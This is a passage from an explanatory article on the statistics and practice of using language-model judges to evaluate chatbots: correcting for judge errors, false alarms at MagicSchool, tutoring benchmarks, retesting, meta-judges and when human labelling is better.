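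$$\frac{1}{s+c-1}\sqrt{\frac{f(1-f)}{n} + \frac{(1-\theta)^2\,c(1-c)}{m_0} + \frac{\theta^2\,s(1-s)}{m_1}}$$

With 1,000 judged conversations and labels for 100 sound and 50 flawed ones, the hotel's estimated failure rate of 10% has a standard error of 4.3 percentage points. The true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 18%, so the hotel can't tell whether it exceeds the 5% limit. About four fifths of the variance comes from uncertainty in the judge's specificity, the share of sound conversations it correctly passes. When most conversations are sound, a small error in that share changes the estimate a lot, so extra labels should go mainly to sound conversations. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten of each kind first, then using those results to decide how to divide the rest.

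They also give an example in which about 200 labelled cases are enough for an interval narrower than 0.1. That example is unusually favourable because the judge's raw score is 30%, which its errors alone would produce. The corrected rate is therefore 0, and the part of the interval below 0 is cut off. With the same judge and a raw score of 50%, 200 labels give an interval about 0.21 wide, and narrowing it to 0.1 would take nearly 900 labels.

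### When the correction fails

The correction is unreliable for weak judges because it divides by a number close to zero. If a judge has a sensitivity of 0.5 and a specificity of 0.6, the divisor is 0.1, so an increase in the flag rate from 42% to 43% raises the corrected rate from 20% to 30%.

The correction also fails if the judge's error rates on the test data differ from those in use. Planted flaws are often easier to spot than real ones. If the hotel's judge catches 80% of planted flaws but only 40% of real ones, a flag rate of 17% means that 23% of conversations are flawed, not 10%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses the correction to estimate how often comments from different reviewers of a scientific paper are similar. Its judge's sensitivity (61 of 70) and specificity (91 of 94) were measured on 164 labelled pairs, and the paper acknowledges that the correction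 assumes both stay constant over 65,704 pairs.

Comparisons between systems are especially prone to error. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had judges mark two models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded any lead. The judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones but did better on Qwen's. Fiedler advises measuring the judge's sensitivity and specificity separately for each system, and making weaker claims if these differ between systems or if their sum is close to 1.

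Another method, prediction-powered inference, does not use sensitivity or specificity. The developer takes the share of all conversations that the judge flags and adds the average difference between people's labels and the judge's on a random sample. If the judge flags 17% of all conversations, and in the sample people flag 11% and the judge flags 18%, the estimate is 17 + (11 − 18), or 10%. Lee and colleagues point out that this works only if failures are as common in the labelled sample as in the rest of the conversations, a condition the Rogan-Gladen correction does not require. In Fiedler's biology test, a refined version of the method at least put the right model ahead, but estimated its lead at about 14 points.

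A judge that agrees well with people can still need correction. In an example Arawjo gives with simulated data, a student changes a chatbot's prompt to make its writing plainer and shorter. The change improves the feedback by 1.5 points out of 25, but the judge gives longer text higher scores, so its scores show no difference between the versions. The usual check would miss this problem because the judge's scores agree closely with human ratings, with an intraclass correlation of 0.83. Correcting the scores with prediction-powered inference, using 15 human labels for each version, gives an estimated gain of 1.43 points.

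### One failure in 10,000

False alarms become a bigger problem when failures are rare. Suppose one reply in 10,000 contains a certain failure, and a judge always catches it but also flags 1.7% of sound replies. Among 10,000 replies, it raises one correct flag and about 170 false ones, so its precision is about 0.6%. If checking a flag takes three minutes, checking all 171 takes over eight hours. For half the flags to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.01%.

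The LLM judges at MagicSchool, a company that makes AI products for teachers and school students, had exactly this precision. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's 21 evaluators, each of which looks for one kind of failure, such as excessive praise or a factual error. The evaluators were run on 2,482 replies to difficult invented requests and produced about 52,000 verdicts. They raised 4,002 flags, of which 24 were right. The false-alarm rate was about 7.6%, higher than in the example above, but failures were also more common.

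The team then made three kinds of change:

- **Repeated runs.** The same judge checks a reply up to five times, and the reply fails only if every run fails it. The first pass ends the process.
- **A model for each evaluator.** Claude Sonnet 4.5 handles most questions of tone and teaching, while GPT-5.4 handles most checks of structure and mathematics.
- **Softer rubrics.** Many evaluators now flag only failures that are unambiguous or that dominate the reply. The old rubric for excessive praise could fail a reply for three compliments close together, even if useful corrections surrounded them. The new one requires praise to be the main substance of the reply.

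Afterwards the evaluators raised 88 flags, of which 43 were correct, so precision rose to 49%. The false-alarm rate fell to about 0.09%. An evaluator for shallow answers changed the most, from flagging 55% of all replies to flagging 0.12%.

Repeated runs probably contributed less than the rubrics. If a judge wrongly flagged 10% of sound replies at random, requiring three flags in a row would remove 99% of these false alarms. When MagicSchool went from one run to three for three evaluators and changed nothing else, flags fell by only about 40%, so the judge evidently tends to make the same mistakes on each run. Rohlfs and colleagues also consider the rubrics the main cause, though they did not test each change separately.

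The improvement is real but probably smaller on new conversations, because the team tuned the evaluators on the same 2,482 replies it used to measure the result. It also checked the first 4,002 flags partly by fixed rules and the last 88 entirely by hand. Thirty of the 43 correct flags concern replies that were cut off or badly formed, which are fairly easy to recognise. Five other evaluators, which check whether a chatbot followed long lists of instructions, still raised too many flags and are not among the 21.

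### Do severe failures stand in for subtle ones?

A judge can reduce false alarms by flagging less, so MagicSchool also checked that its evaluators still caught real failures. The team built 570 examples of severe failures, such as a reply that comments on a student's essay but ignores a disclosure of self-harm in it. Eight of the 21 evaluators missed at least one example before the changes, but the final evaluators caught them all.

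Each set is small, with 12 to 79 examples. Even with a perfect score, the true capture rate could be as low as 73.5% for the smallest set and 95.4% for the largest. These limits are slightly more cautious than the rule of three. The selection of examples also favours the evaluators, because the team kept only cases on which several LLM judges agreed with the human reviewers. That step would probably have removed any severe failures that LLMs tend to overlook.

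The team deliberately left borderline cases out of the set, so it cannot show whether subtle failures still get through, and the changes are likely to affect those failures most. Here is what requiring five flags in a row would do if the runs were independent.

| Chance that one run flags the failure | Chance that all five runs flag it |
|---|---|
| 99% | 95% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 50% | 3% |

Real runs are not independent, so the losses would be smaller. Correct flags also rose from 24 to 43, which suggests that the new evaluators did not ignore everything difficult. But the two checks differed, and most of the 43 flags were for broken formatting.

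Severe examples are useful as a minimum test for a judge. MagicSchool rejected one version of a safety rubric because it passed a reply that answered a student's academic question but ignored the student's words "I can't take this anymore". To measure how well a judge catches subtler failures, testers need conversations with flaws deliberately added at several levels of severity, as well as real cases from user complaints. Reading a random sample of conversations the judge didn't flag can reveal common failures it missed, but is unlikely to reveal very rare ones. If one conversation in 10,000 contains the failure, a sample of 300 has only a 3% chance of including it.

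### Known outcomes for a tutoring judge

*SIT-Eval* gives its judge of AI tutors a known-answer test that includes subtler failures. The tutors teach school mathematics and should follow 12 rules, such as asking what an ambiguous answer means and not solving the problem for the student. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 500 dialogues in which the tutor was meant to follow the rules half the time and break them the other half. Three experts checked 100 of the dialogues and found only 0.85% of the items wrong or unclear.

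The judge, also Claude Sonnet 4.5, was right in 2,655 of 3,145 decisions, or 84.4%. Its accuracy varied widely by rule. It was 100% for responding to a student's emotions, but only 77% for giving away information and 72% for adapting an explanation. The judge was also too strict, with more than twice as many incorrect failing verdicts as incorrect passing ones. A developer who knows this can trust the judge more on some rules than on others.

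However, these error rates may not apply to real tutors. If half of the 3,145 decisions concerned replies that followed the rule, the judge passed about 78% of those and 9% of the rest. At those rates, no tutor could score above 78%, but the best one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the rules in its prompt, scored 82%. The correction formula raises that to 106%, which is impossible. The mix of rules may explain some of this, or the judge may pass a real tutor's good replies more often than good scripted ones.

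Claude wrote the test dialogues, judged them and came first among the tutors. To check for favouritism, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge the two best tutors again. Claude still led Gemini 2.5 Pro, by 84.3% to 79.0%. The researchers say this preserves the original five-point gap, but their main results show a nine-point gap (82% to 73%), so some of Claude's lead may depend on the judge.

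### When to test again

*Dear Algo* (2026) points out that a test result applies only to the exact combination of model version, prompt, rubric, scale, settings and threshold that was tested. Changing any of them requires a new test. When a vendor upgraded a judge model used at MagicSchool, the pass rate for factual accuracy fell from 97% to 11% in one day, although the products had not changed. A newer model is also not always a better judge. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked below its predecessor at finding flaws in conversations.

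Retesting a judge after a change takes little work because the labels apply to the conversations and remain valid when the judge changes. *Who judges the LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Messiaen and Berenstein, 2026) describes how Giskard, a company that tests AI systems for security flaws, stores past conversations with the verdicts that people expect. A program reruns the judge after each change and reports any verdict that differs from the expected one. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) adds a manual step in which a person reads the judge's reasoning before looking at the scores.

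A new version of the chatbot requires more human labeling, because the judge may make different errors on its replies. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* checked its judge on 21 responses from a newer Claude model that had replaced an older one. That is enough to detect a collapse in accuracy but not a moderate decline.

Developers should also record what they did, so that others can tell which results still apply. *LLJ Cards* (2026) provides a form for this. The form covers, among other things, whether the test set included hard cases, what the criteria leave out, and how the developers decided to stop tuning.

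### Can another model check the judge?

Some researchers use a second LLM, called a meta-judge, to check the judge's verdicts. The meta-judge receives the conversation, the verdict and usually the judge's reasons, then scores the verdict or chooses the best of several. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* surveys this work and cites one system that raised precision by over 15% on JudgeBench by discarding verdicts that scored below a threshold.

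Precision does not measure what is lost by discarding verdicts. Suppose a judge is right about 70 of 100 conversations, and a meta-judge keeps 60 of its verdicts, of which 51 are right. Precision rises from 70% to 85%, but 40 conversations no longer have a verdict, and 19 of the discarded verdicts were correct.

One objection to using a meta-judge is that it must be tested too. The survey lists shared biases among the method's weaknesses, along with cost and sensitivity to the prompt.

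One reply is that checking a verdict against a known answer is easier than reaching the verdict. To detect that a chatbot booked 15 May instead of 14 May, a judge may have to compare the second turn of a conversation with the eleventh. A checker given the planted error only has to determine whether the judge's explanation mentions the date. When the verdict is a simple pass or fail, as it is at Giskard, a program can compare it with the known answer without using a model.

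This works well for tests with planted flaws, but live conversations have no answer key. A meta-judge can still help catch false alarms in live conversations by checking what the first judge flagged, but it has nothing to check when the first judge misses a flaw.

Even when a second model is used to screen out false alarms, its agreement is weak evidence that a reported failure is real. MagicSchool had a second model re-examine 140,000 failures that its evaluators had reported over six months, and it confirmed about 6%, or 8,400. If only 0.6% of the original reports were right, as in the later benchmark, about 840 of the failures would be real, and at least nine in ten of the confirmed reports would still be false.

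### What people still have to rate

Running the judge usually costs less than the human time needed to label test conversations and read flags. MagicSchool's panels cost little more than a single run, because most replies pass on the first run. Including the earlier turns and the user's messages costs more, so many of MagicSchool's evaluators are given only the reply, which hides any flaw that depends on earlier turns.

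Sometimes people's labelling time is better used to rate conversations directly than to test a judge. The hotel used 150 labels to measure its judge's errors and got a range of 2% to 18% for the failure rate. If people had instead labelled 150 random conversations and found failures in 10%, the range would have been about 5% to 15% without a judge. By Lee and colleagues' formula, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs about 93% on both to estimate a 10% failure rate more precisely than the same number of direct labels. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes was accurate enough to improve on direct human rating, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

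The judge has other uses, such as finding individual failures among conversations that nobody has time to read. Prediction-powered inference can also combine its scores with human labels. Arawjo gives a formula for how many labels the combination is worth:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N_{\text{lab}}}{1-\rho^2\left(1-\frac{N_{\text{lab}}}{N}\right)}$$

Here $N_{\text{lab}}$ is the number of conversations that people label, *N* is the total number of conversations, and ρ is the correlation between the judge and people. If people label 50 of 1,000 conversations, a judge with a correlation of 0.63 makes those labels as informative as about 81 labels without a judge. With a correlation of 0.32, the highest any judge achieved on the recorded conversations between strangers, they are only as informative as 55.

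Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels for each system under comparison and a squared correlation of at least 0.4. If the squared correlation is below 0.2, the developer should improve the judge or rely on people's ratings alone. Arawjo also advises rating everything by hand when there are few enough conversations to do so, or when people do not agree well on what they are rating. More raters or a clearer definition will also help when agreement is poor.

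People also have to make the final decision when an error could do serious harm. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* recommends judges for screening and for spotting declines between versions, but not for final approval in such cases. NAAIMES likewise advises periodic human review alongside automatic scoring. MagicSchool relies on complaints from teachers and students to find failures that nobody thought to plant.
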